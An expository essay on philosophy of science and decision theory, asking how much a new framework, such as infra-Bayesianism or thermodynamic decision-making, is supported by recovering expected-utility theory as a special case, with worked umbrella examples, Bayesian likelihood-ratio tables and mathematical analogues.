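# Recovering classical theory as a special case: when it supports a new framework and when it does not

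## What does it mean for a new framework to recover a classical theory?

In decision theory, as in physics, a new formal theory recovers an older one when it gives the older theory's results under some special condition. For example, special relativity gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's mechanics at speeds far below that of light. Authors who propose a generalization often prove such a result early and list it among their findings. Judging how much the result supports the new theory is a separate and harder problem.

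A *framework* here is a formal theory proposed as a generalization of an established one, the *classical theory*. A *recovery* is a proof or test showing that the framework gives the classical theory's results when some parameter or structure takes a particular value.

For theories of rational choice, the classical theory is mostly expected-utility maximization, a rule for choosing, combined with Bayesian updating, a rule for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It also lists four phenomena that cause problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, probabilities too imprecise to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. Many of the alternative theories developed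 in response to these problems keep the classical theory as a special case.

### The classical theory in one decision

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Take each outcome the act might have, multiply its utility (a number for how strongly the agent prefers it) by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

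Bayesian updating governs how the probabilities change when evidence arrives. The agent assigns degrees of belief, or credences, to mutually exclusive possibilities so that they sum to 1. In the procedure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The ratios among the remaining credences stay the same.

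Suppose the walker owns a barometer that reads either high or low, and begins with these credences: 0.1 for rain and a high reading, 0.5 for rain and a low reading, 0.3 for dry weather and a high reading, and 0.1 for dry weather and a low reading. The total credence in rain is still 0.6. The barometer then reads high, so both low-reading possibilities drop to zero, leaving 0.1 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather. Multiplying these by 2.5 gives 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather, which reverses the walker's decision.

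| Act | Utility if it rains | Utility if dry | Expected utility before the reading | Expected utility after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7.5 |

### Recovery at a value and recovery in a limit

Now suppose the walker distrusts the barometer, allows for any probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.6, and rates each act by its lowest expected utility over that range. This is a simple example of infra-Bayesianism, a framework that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them (strictly, a generalization of such sets). Leaving the umbrella now rates 4, its expected utility at a rain probability of 0.6, so the walker takes the umbrella. If the range shrinks to the single value 0.25, the lowest expected utility is the ordinary expected utility, so the rating returns to 7.5 and the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

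This is recovery at a parameter value. The two theories agree exactly on every decision the walker could face, because the minimum of a single number is that number. The classical theory is a nested model here, meaning that we get it from the larger model by fixing the size of the set at one.

Recovery in a limit is looser. Suppose the walker's choices are noisy and follow the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of each act is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly choice follows utility. Before the barometer reading, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. The walker takes it 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. The probability stays below 100% at every finite β, and the classical choice becomes certain only in the limit as β goes to infinity,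 or equivalently as the temperature goes to zero.

The rate of approach also depends on the decision. If the two acts differed by 0.01 instead of 1, a walker with β = 5 would pick the better one only 51% of the time. So a proof about the limit does not show how large β must be before the classical theory approximates an agent's behavior well. This question does not arise when the recovery is exact at a particular value, but it is still unclear whether real agents ever have that value.

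### How authors report recoveries

A limit recovery can be prominent enough to appear in a paper's abstract. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the computational cost of deciding. The agent starts with a prior tendency to choose each action and incurs an information cost for moving away from it. They write in the abstract that when computational costs are ignored, "the maximum expected utility principle is recovered".

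The body of the paper expresses this in terms of β. The cost term is multiplied by 1/β, so it vanishes as β goes to infinity, and the agent then always selects the action with the greatest gain. At β = 0 the agent has no resources and follows its prior tendency, and as β goes to minus infinity it reliably selects the worst action.

Ortega and Braun also recover several schemes from control theory by setting β separately for the agent's actions and for its observations. In one scheme, the agent maximizes expected utility in an uncertain environment. In another, robust control, it plans for the worst the environment could do. After the high reading, an agent that maximizes expected utility leaves the umbrella at home, while one that assumes the worst weather takes it. Since the framework contains both schemes, containing a theory can't by itself be a sign that the theory is right or that its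 critics are wrong.

A recent example of recovery at a value appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards by trying actions. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems with finitely many outcomes. They list as one of their contributions that their design recovers ordinary Bayesian behavior in the "degenerate case", where the set of evaluations effectively has one member and all the uncertainty is ordinary probabilistic uncertainty.

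In their recovery, a set with one member makes the agent's rating of a policy an ordinary expected value and turns the infra-Bayesian update into Bayes' rule. They also compared a one-member infra-Bayesian agent with a conventional Bayesian agent that had the same hypotheses and the same uniform prior. The comparison used four versions of a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two options with unknown chances of paying out. Under matched random seeds, the two agents' curves for accumulated regret (reward lost compared with the best policy) and for choice of arm coincided exactly. They expected this result, since the minimum over a single member is, as they put it, vacuous.

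### A check and a recommendation

Aryal and colleagues mention this recovery for two purposes. They call it a sanity check on the formalism and their implementation when they introduce the update rule, and in their conclusion they write that it confirms that infra-Bayesianism "generalizes rather than replaces classical reasoning".

Recovering the classical theory helps catch mistakes. With one member, the two agents should compute the same quantities, so a difference between their curves would have indicated an error in the update rule or the code. The curves agreed, so this sign of error was absent. This check works whether or not infra-Bayesianism is a good theory of choice.

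The wording of the conclusion is more ambiguous. Read strictly, it claims that the classical theory is a special case of the new one, which is correct. But the paragraph around it presents infra-Bayesian agents as a step toward more robust systems, so many readers will also take it as a recommendation. The implied argument would be roughly that we have good reasons to trust the classical theory, and the framework agrees with it wherever the classical assumptions hold, so we can trust the framework too and lose nothing by adopting it. Using a recovery as a reason to believe or adopt the framework requires far more than using it as a check. In particular, it requires an explanation of why trust earned in the special case extends to the framework's advice in all other cases, which is the only advice that distinguishes it from the classical theory.

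### Why agent foundations leans on recoveries

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for an idealized agent to have goals, to learn about a world that contains it, and to plan. The field has few experiments to draw on. Altair, a researcher in the field, wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he cannot experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist. He described his methods as almost exclusively mathematical and said he spends his days reading mathematics and trying to formulate and prove theorems.

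Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, gives a more positive reason for working this way. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she argues that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them mathematically and are "not bottlenecked on empirical data". She wants experiments alongside the theory and has plans for an experimental group, but acknowledges that her research has much less contact with experimental work than some other parts of the field. Aryal and colleagues also describe existing work on infra-Bayesianism as mostly theoretical.

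A commenter under Altair's post objected that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, there are vastly more that look similar and fail, and that only observation can tell them apart. The commenter added that humans and present AI models are available to experiment on. Another commenter answered by listing ideas that began in first-principles thinking, including Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments. The objector replied that such ideas earned their standing only after experimenters had tested them, repaired them and discarded their competitors. I think the objector has the stronger argument on at least one point, because the list shows that armchair reasoning can produce good theories but doesn't provide a way to identify them beforehand.

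Researchers who cannot wait for experiments have to choose between frameworks using theorems. A theorem that recovers a classical theory is unusually attractive because it ties an unfamiliar object to a theory that most readers already accept, and an outsider can grasp it without mastering the rest of the formalism. Recovery also fits the way some of this work proceeds. Kosoy told Petillo that her research program starts from classical reinforcement learning theory and from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of a perfect Bayesian agent, and then looks for the ingredients they lack. A theory built by adding to a classical one will tend to contain it as a special case.

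There is some precedent in physics for expecting a new framework to recover the classical theory. The philosopher of science Heinz Post held in 1971 that any acceptable new theory should explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. Hartmann, reviewing a collection of essays on Post's work, calls this rule the General Correspondence Principle. AI alignment theorists know the same idea as "Egan's Law". *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, a post that tries to turn the law into a theorem, describes it as requiring new models to reproduce old ones to the extent that the old ones match reality.

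Both statements give a condition that a new theory must meet. A great many theories may meet it, and neither statement gives a way to rank them. Both also assume that observation has already supported the older theory, and decision theory differs from mechanics in this respect. Expected utility, as a theory of how people should choose, rests on arguments about rationality. As a description of how people do choose, it makes wrong predictions in many real situations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A framework that recovers expected utility can therefore inherit at most the support those arguments provide.

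A stronger objection is that recovering the classical theory is weak evidence for a framework when the framework's construction guarantees the recovery. The people who design a framework already know the classical theory, and they can add a new parameter with a setting that switches the addition off. The framework will then recover the classical theory even if the addition is a bad idea. The objection does not apply to an unforced recovery, meaning one that could have failed.

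## How easily can a framework be built to contain classical theory?

A designer who wants a guaranteed recovery can start from the classical valuation and blend something else into it. Let C(a) be the expected utility of an act a, and let X(a) be any other number attached to that act. Define

V(a) = (1 − θ) × C(a) + θ × X(a), with θ between 0 and 1,

and let the agent choose the act with the highest V. When θ = 0, V(a) = 1 × C(a) + 0 × X(a) = C(a). That line is the whole recovery proof. It requires X(a) to be a finite number and nothing more, so X can be sensible, foolish or random.

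### Mixing expected utility with a letter count

For the walker with the umbrella, let X be the number of letters in the act's English name, which is 12 for "take umbrella" and 13 for "leave umbrella". Before the barometer reading, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so V is 5 + 7θ for taking it and 4 + 9θ for leaving it.

| θ | V of "take umbrella" | V of "leave umbrella" | Choice |
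|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | Take (the classical choice) |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.25 | Take |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 10.25 | 10.75 | Leave |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Leave |

Above θ = 0.5 the walker leaves the umbrella because "leave" is one letter longer than "take". If the walker calls the first act "bring umbrella" instead, which has 13 letters, its V at θ = 0.75 is 11. That exceeds the 10.75 for leaving the umbrella, so the walker carries it. The synonym changes the decision even though the weather and the walker's preferences are the same. Nobody should accept a theory of choice with this property. Yet at θ = 0 the theory recovers expected-utility maximization exactly, for every decision the walker could face.

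The letter-count theory also recovers the classical theory in the limit as θ goes to zero, because V differs from C by θ × (X − C). Suppose the classically best act beats every other act by at least Δ in expected utility, and the letter counts differ by at most R. The best act then still ranks first whenever θ is below Δ/(Δ + R). For the walker, Δ and R are both 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table. An author could truthfully report that the two theories agree for small θ and first disagree, as θ grows, on the closest decisions. But this should not reassure readers, because the same is true for any X whose values stay within a fixed range.

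Economists use the same mixture to test statistical models. Davidson and MacKinnon (1980), in *Several Tests for Model Specification in the Presence of Alternative Hypotheses*, tested a model against a rival when neither is a special case of the other. They first fit the rival to the data, then fit a mixture that gives weight 1 − α to the tested model's prediction and weight α to the rival's. Setting α = 0 recovers the tested model, and the investigator need not believe the rival.

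The information in this procedure comes from the estimate of α, which, with enough data, approaches 0 if the tested model is true and 1 if the rival is true. An investigator who swaps the two models and repeats the test may reject both. In later work, Davidson and MacKinnon describe their tests as developments of an earlier technique called artificial nesting. The nesting is artificial because the investigator builds the mixture to contain the tested model, so the model's presence there is no evidence for the mixture.

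### Switches, unions and idle assumptions

The mixture works only if X is a number that can be added to a utility. A switch avoids this requirement. Let s be either 0 or 1. If s = 0, the agent maximizes expected utility, and if s = 1, the agent follows some other procedure, which could be a coin toss or alphabetical order. The framework then contains classical theory by definition, as the case where s = 0, whatever the other procedure is.

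A switch can also be the coefficient of a new term, as in V = C + λN, where setting λ = 0 turns the new term off. Ortega and Braun's information cost has the same form, with 1/β as its coefficient. Resembling the horoscope rule in this way does not discredit the information cost, but a term that vanishes in the limit can be well or badly chosen, so the information cost needs support beyond the fact that it recovers classical theory.

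One way to build a framework that contains classical theory is to combine the class of all agents that maximize expected utility with any other class of agents. The new theory is that every agent belongs to one class or the other. It contains classical theory because any set is a subset of its union with another set.

A union rules out less than the classical theory does. Suppose the walker decides about the umbrella on ten mornings with known probabilities of rain, none of them exactly 0.5, where the two acts would tie. With the walker's utilities fixed, the classical theory allows one sequence of choices out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A union with agents who always pick the act with the longer name allows at most two sequences. A union with the class of all possible agents still contains the classical theory, but it allows all 1,024 sequences, so it fits whatever the walker does and predicts nothing.

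A theorist can build a framework that contains the classical theory by adding an idle assumption, one that has no bearing on choice. For example, the theorist might propose that agents maximize expected utility and that an undetectable crystal stores their utilities. This new theory implies the classical one because a conjunction implies each of its parts. The theorist doesn't need to set a parameter to recover the classical theory, because the two theories give the same advice in every case.

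Idle assumptions are harder to spot in mathematical form. Suppose a theorist multiplies every expected utility by a positive constant κ, called "strength of will". With κ = 3, the walker rates the two acts at 15 and 12 instead of 5 and 4, and still takes the umbrella. Every other positive κ gives the same choice, because multiplying by a positive number preserves order. Since κ has no effect on what the agent does, the theorist can claim to recover the classical choices at every value of κ, which sounds stronger than recovering them at a single value. But the conjunction of classical theory and the claim about strength of will can be no more probable than classical theory alone.

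### Agreement on every case so far

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to pose a problem about evidence. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every green emerald examined before the date is therefore also grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

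Goodman's wider conclusions are controversial. Norton points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that philosophers had long known that past patterns can continue in many ways. He says Goodman added the argument that no theory of induction can choose between the continuations, which Norton rejects. Only the older point, that many continuations are possible, matters for recoveries.

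Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, expresses that older point as a formula. The usual law for the distance of a falling body below a fixed level is s = a + ut + ½gt². Suppose someone has confirmed it at the times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. Now add the term

f(t) × (t − t₁)(t − t₂) … (t − tₙ),

where f is any function that stays finite at those times. The product is zero at each observed time, so the new law matches every observation as well as the old one does. At the next instant, a suitable f can produce any distance whatever. Jeffreys concludes that infinitely many laws agree with past experience, and that applied mathematicians choose the simplest. He thinks this choice is essential to their work and that deductive logic cannot justify it.

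The formula carries over to decisions. Suppose theorists have examined only two cases, the walker's choices at rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of rain. Keep the value of taking it at 5, and define

V(leave) = 10 × (1 − p) + 100 × (p − 0.6)(p − 0.25).

The new formula gives 4 at p = 0.6 and 7.5 at p = 0.25, exactly the classical values. At p = 0.4 the classical expected utility is 6, so a classical walker leaves the umbrella at home. The new formula gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the new walker takes it. The designer has added a term that is zero in every examined case, and the proof of recovery relies only on the fact that a product with a zero factor is zero. If someone then examines p = 0.4, the designer can multiply the term by (p − 0.4) to recover the classical value there too.

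This construction is weaker than the mixture in one respect. At θ = 0, it agrees with the classical theory only on a finite list of decisions, while the mixture agrees on every decision. A proof that covers all decisions would therefore exclude this construction, but a demonstration on sample problems would not. If Aryal and colleagues had not also given a general derivation, their matching curves on four bandit problems would have been compatible with an agent that departs from Bayesian behavior on a fifth.

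### Cheap generalization in mathematics

Mathematicians have long complained about easy generalizations. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, Polya (1954) divides generalizations into cheap and valuable ones. The cheap kind, he writes, "dilutes a little idea with a big terminology". The valuable kind brings together and condenses several good ideas, as group theory did by giving a common expression to ideas that had been scattered across algebra, number theory, geometry and crystallography. He adds that examples of the cheap kind would be easy to quote, but that he does not want to antagonize people.

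Haghi, Rezapour and Shahzad (2011), in *Some fixed point generalizations are not real generalizations*, did give examples. A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. A classic theorem, which Stefan Banach published in 1922, concerns functions that pull points together. Write d(x, y) for the distance between x and y, and suppose that

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ k × d(x, y) for every x and y, with k below 1.

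If the space is complete, meaning roughly that it has no gaps, then f has exactly one fixed point.

Later authors introduced a second function g and relaxed the condition to d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ k × d(g(x), g(y)). Under further assumptions, they proved that f and g take the same value at some point. Setting g(x) = x turns this condition into Banach's and the conclusion into a fixed point of f, so it again takes only one line to recover the older theorem from the newer one.

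Haghi and colleagues showed that the generalized theorem can also be derived from the classical one. A review on the mathematics portal MaRDI's page for *Some fixed point generalizations are not real generalizations* explains the main step, which is to define a function h that sends g(x) to f(x). The relaxed condition on f and g is then Banach's original condition on h. By Banach's theorem, h has a fixed point, and f and g agree at any x that g sends to that point.

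Take f(x) = 2x + 6 and g(x) = 4x on the real numbers. Banach's theorem does not apply to f directly, because f doubles distances. But g quadruples them, so the relaxed condition holds with k = ½. The function h must send 4x to 2x + 6, so h(u) = u/2 + 6. This function halves distances, and its fixed point is 12. Since g(3) = 12 and f(3) = 12, the two functions meet at x = 3, and Banach's theorem was enough to prove that they would meet.

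In general, g may send several points to the same value. Haghi and colleagues handle this with a short lemma. They choose one point for each value that g takes, so that g is one-to-one on the set of chosen points and still takes all its values there.

The letter-count theory leads to new and bad advice, whereas the fault of these generalizations is that the relaxed condition adds little that mathematicians could not already derive. Recovering the special case reveals neither fault. The reviewer accepts that the condition with g is more general as stated, and a corollary can be convenient to have written out, but it is wrong to claim that the condition goes substantially beyond the original theorem.

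The same pattern appears in neighboring work. Di Bari and Vetro (2013), in *Common fixed points for three or four mappings*, derive some results about three or four functions from the corresponding results about two. Other authors generalized distance from a number to a vector. According to *TVS-cone metric spaces as a special case of metric spaces* (2012), many of the resulting theorems are weaker than the ordinary ones, because they assume the contraction condition for a family of distance measures when one would be enough.

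The 2011 paper urged authors to make sure their generalizations were real, but the problem continued. Semenov (2017), in *On the equivalence of certain statements on fixed points of contractions*, shows that a series of generalized contractions from 2012 to 2016 reduce to known notions. The reviewer of the 2011 paper had written that reversing the growth of superfluous publications would be harder than exposing their insignificance. These papers show that authors can mistake a theorem that contains an earlier one for an advance, even in pure mathematics, where readers can check every step. They do not establish what share of the field's generalizations are empty.

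### Does it matter that nobody proposes absurd extensions?

The letter-count theory contains classical theory as a special case, so passing that test cannot be what separates a good framework from a bad one. The constructions above are not evidence that published frameworks resemble them, since no one would publish the letter-count theory. Real proposals have motives, such as the effort of deliberation or the wish to be cautious when probabilities are unknown. Readers reject the letter count because they look at X itself and at the theory's advice when θ is above zero. Support for a serious framework has to come from the same kind of inspection.

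Bad additions can also be hard to recognize. If we reverse the sign of the letter count and call it a "description cost", the walker rates acts lower when they take longer to specify. This sounds like a plausible theory of limited attention, but the recovery proof is unchanged and the problem with synonyms remains. Frameworks with sets of probabilities allow a similar substitution. Rating acts by their highest expected utility instead of their lowest turns a cautious walker into a reckless one, and both ratings reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member.

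The reply is stronger if some serious proposals would fail the test. Recovering classical theory would then help sort the proposals people actually make, even though it cannot exclude every absurd one. This requires that the recovery not be built in, which is possible when researchers derive a rule from assumptions they chose for other reasons and only afterward check whether expected utility is a special case.

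## How much does a successful recovery raise the probability that a framework is right?

The evidential value of a recovery depends on how easily a bad framework could have produced it. Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic. Let G be the claim that a framework is a good one, and let R be the result that it recovers the classical theory. Then

odds on G after learning R = odds on G before × P(R|G) / P(R|not G).

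The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a good framework would recover the classical theory, P(R|G), divided by the probability that a bad one would, P(R|not G). If good and bad frameworks recover the theory equally often, the ratio is 1 and the recovery is no evidence either way.

### Passing and failing

Suppose a reader gives a new framework a probability of 0.2 of being good, and expects a good framework to recover the classical theory with probability 0.99. Suppose also that a bad framework recovers it with probability 0.9. Out of 1,000 such frameworks, about 198 of the 200 good ones and 720 of the 800 bad ones would recover the theory. Good frameworks make up 198 of those 918, so a successful recovery raises the probability that the framework is good from 0.2 to only about 0.22.

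If a bad framework passes with probability 0.05, only 40 bad ones pass. Good frameworks then make up 198 of the 238 that pass, so passing raises the probability that a framework is good to 0.83.

| Chance that a bad framework passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of G after a pass | Probability of G after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
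| 0.05 | 19.8 | 0.83 | 0.003 |

Failure is damaging in every row, because a good framework hardly ever fails. The value of a pass varies far more. In the top row, a pass adds about 0.016 to the probability of G and a failure removes about 0.176, eleven times as much. A pass is also eleven times as likely as a failure, so the expected gain and loss cancel. They have to cancel, because a reader who expected the test to raise the probability on average should have raised it already. Recovery can therefore be a sensible requirement for a framework even when it is poor evidence for it.

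The likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1/P(R|not G). If bad frameworks pass 90% of the time, the probability after a pass is only 0.22, even if every good framework passes. The mixture of expected utility with a letter count satisfies R by construction, whether or not the added term is sensible, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Several recoveries that are each weak evidence for a framework do not add up to strong evidence. Five independent recoveries, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.29. The increase is smaller when one adjustable parameter produces several recoveries together, as often happens, because a reader who knows about the first should already expect the rest.

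### What "good" can mean for a theory of choice

A good theory in physics is at least approximately true, and observers can check its predictions. A normative framework describes how an agent should choose and makes no predictions about nature, so G must mean something else here.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, says Bayesians can be seen either as policing thought, correcting people who break the principles of right reasoning, or as designing an ideal learning machine. Garber sees little difference between the two, but they suggest different standards for a framework. If Bayesians are policing thought, a good framework obeys principles such as coherence, which forbids an agent to accept a series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. If they are designing a learning machine, a good framework produces agents that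 perform well in a stated range of environments.

Whatever standard a reader prefers, G has to be about the framework's advice outside the classical special case, because the framework differs from the classical theory only there. A workable definition is that G holds if this advice meets a standard the reader chose beforehand.

The choice of standard can determine whether a framework's advice is right. The walker described earlier allows any probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.6 and takes the umbrella because its lowest expected utility is higher. If the standard is the worst expected utility over that range, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the advice is right. But leaving it scores 5.75 if the standard is average performance when all the probabilities in the range are equally common. Taking it still scores 5, so the advice is wrong by that standard. The recovery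 proof is the same in both cases and uses neither standard, so a reader whose only doubt is which standard to use learns nothing about G from R.

### Would the test have caught a bad framework?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion about easy tests without assigning probabilities to theories. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls this probability the severity of the test. In the top row of the table, only one bad framework in ten fails the recovery test, compared with 19 in 20 in the bottom row.

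In the top row, the recovery raises the framework's probability by 0.016 under Bayes' theorem, but it provides no evidence under Mayo's minimal principle when little has been done that would have exposed a flaw. This difference is negligible for a reader deciding what to believe.

Severity and posterior probability diverge more when good frameworks are rare. Suppose only one framework in 1,000 is good, and a bad one passes with probability 0.05. A pass then raises the probability that a framework is good from 0.001 to about 0.02. The framework has passed a fairly severe test but is still very probably bad. Critics of Mayo think this low posterior probability is what matters. Dethier replies that they have not substantiated their claim that error probabilities, such as the rate at which a test passes bad theories, are less relevant to knowledge than posterior probabilities. Both numbers are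 useful to someone deciding whether to adopt a framework. But passing a severe test doesn't show how many bad candidates there were, and there may be many in a field where proposals are easy to write down.

### Support for the classical part does not spread

The previous section described a theorist who adds an idle assumption to expected utility theory. The enlarged theory entails everything the original does, so evidence that the original predicts also seems to support the addition. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox.

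Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call a statement X an irrelevant conjunct to a hypothesis H, with respect to evidence E, when P(E|H and X) = P(E|H), meaning that adding X to H does not change how probable E is. They prove that if E supports H, it also supports the conjunction of H and X. They also show that on two of three common measures of support, the conjunction gains less than H alone, unless H already makes X certain.

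The definition covers more than idle assumptions. Let H be the principle that an agent who knows the probabilities should maximize expected utility. Let X be the principle that an agent who does not know them should use the maxmin rule, which picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Let E be a consideration that favors H and concerns only decisions with known probabilities. X has real content, but it is irrelevant to E.

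Suppose H has probability 0.4, X has probability 0.1 independently of H and E, and E has probability 0.9 if H is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Learning E raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.67, and the probability that H and X are both right from 0.04 to 0.067.

| Measure of support from E | H alone | H and X together |
|---|---|---|
| New probability divided by old | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| New probability minus old | 0.27 | 0.027 |
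| Likelihood ratio against the negation | 3.0 | 1.7 |

On the first measure, the conjunction and H gain equally. On the difference measure, the conjunction's gain is H's gain multiplied by P(X|H), which is 0.1 here. The probability of X itself stays at 0.1. The conjunction gained only because its classical half did, and the arithmetic would have been the same if X had been a rule to count letters instead.

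Trusting the classical special case therefore gives us reason to trust the framework's other advice only if the two are connected. A defender could try to connect them, for instance by finding one argument that supports both H and X. The evidence for X would then be that argument, which is not part of the recovery theorem.

Some philosophers think the Bayesian treatment concedes too much. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that the earlier solutions hold only for some measures and merely soften the conflict with intuition. Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, uses the example of a measurement of starlight bending near the sun. By the Bayesian definition, the measurement supports the conjunction of general relativity and the claim that the radioactivity of waste water from Fukushima is within acceptable levels. Mayo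 denies that this is evidence for the conjunction at all, because nobody has tested the claim about the water.

In *Irrelevant conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori (2010) find a more troublesome version of the problem when the evidence goes against the hypothesis. Suppose E turns out to be false in the example above. The likelihood ratio for H is then 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, while the ratio for the conjunction is 0.21. By this measure, the evidence counts less against the theory with the irrelevant addition than against the plain theory. The conjunction is still less probable than the plain theory, but a reader who looked only at the measure of support could wrongly conclude that the addition protects the theory.

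### Learning from a result that everyone already knew

Theorists knew expected-utility theory long before they proposed the frameworks that recover it. This is a problem for any Bayesian account of recoveries, which the philosopher Clark Glymour set out in 1980 and Garber quotes. If scientists already know the evidence E, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given any new theory T. Bayes' theorem then gives P(T|E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T), so old evidence can never support a new theory.

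Explaining a fact that was already known seems to raise the probability that a theory is right. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift, and his confidence in the theory rose.

Garber argues that Einstein learned the logical fact that his theory had this consequence. The usual Bayesian agent could not learn this, because it already knows every logical truth. Garber thinks this idealization should be dropped. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

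Whether the framework recovers the classical theory also follows logically from the definitions, so an agent who knew all of mathematics would give R a probability of 1 or 0 from the start. The values 0.9 and 0.05 therefore describe what a reader expects before working through the proof.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives conditions under which learning that a theory T entails evidence E should raise the probability of T. One is that if T is false, whether T entails E has no bearing on the probability of E. In his example, a friend who has already canceled a ski trip mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket had he gone. The remark doesn't change our estimate of whether he will buy one. Sprenger also requires that T together with the entailment make E certain, and he limits how probable E can be if T is true but doesn't entail it. The probabilities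 are those of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but lacks full knowledge of past observations.

For example, suppose T has a probability of 0.2 and a 50% chance of entailing E, whether or not T is true. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.3 if T is false and 0.4 if T is true but doesn't entail E. Learning E raises the probability of T to 0.37, and then learning that T entails E raises it to 0.45.

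Philosophers dispute whether this solves Glymour's problem. Garber had already argued that imagined credences cannot explain the historical episode, since Einstein's actual confidence rose when he already knew about Mercury. In a later book, Sprenger and Hartmann instead ask whether such a discovery should support the theory for the whole scientific community. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that Sprenger's solution and a related one are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

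The dispute is about surprising discoveries and does not affect how to judge recoveries that were built in from the start. Garber says that if someone constructs a hypothesis specifically to account for a piece of evidence, and knows from the start that it will, then its doing so adds nothing to its credibility. Sprenger derives the same result from his formula. If a theorist adjusts a theory's parameters to yield E, the entailment is certain in advance, so learning it changes no probabilities. An entailment gives more support when it is more surprising.

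A preference for simple theories might expose a built-in recovery even to someone who doesn't know the theory's history. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, a reference page for AI alignment researchers, explains why this works for observations. An imaginary physicist, Dr. Bad, publishes a "theory of gravity" that is only a list of every recorded orbit. The list makes the theory long, and each bit of data in it lowers the theory's prior probability by as much as the theory gains from predicting that bit.

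Mathematical facts are different, because a short definition can generate an unlimited number of them. Demski gives the example of a supposedly new way to predict primes whose code contains a standard method for calculating them. The code can still be short, so we can't detect the cheating by preferring simpler methods. The classical theory's formula for expected utility also takes only one line, so a designer can include it in a larger framework without making the framework much longer.

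### Revised definitions and unreported failures

A recovery that looks unforced in the published paper may still have had little chance of failing. If a theorist's first definition does not recover the classical theory, the theorist can change it and try again, then publish only the version that worked.

If each version of a bad framework independently has a 0.05 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The table shows the effect on a reader who starts with a 0.2 probability that the framework is right and knows how many versions the theorist was prepared to try.

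| Versions the theorist would try | Chance that a bad framework passes eventually | Probability of G after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

With 45 attempts, a demanding test becomes as uninformative as the easy one. Real theorists would need fewer attempts, since they can see why a version failed and correct that fault. Mayo (2025) describes the equivalent problem in statistics, where researchers' flexibility makes it easy to find an impressive-looking but spurious effect.

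Revising a framework after a failed recovery is often honest and useful, because the failure may reveal a mistake in a definition, and correcting it may improve the framework's advice everywhere. Such an improvement gives the reader some reason to think better of the framework. But the recovery is no longer an independent test once the theorist starts revising the framework to achieve it.

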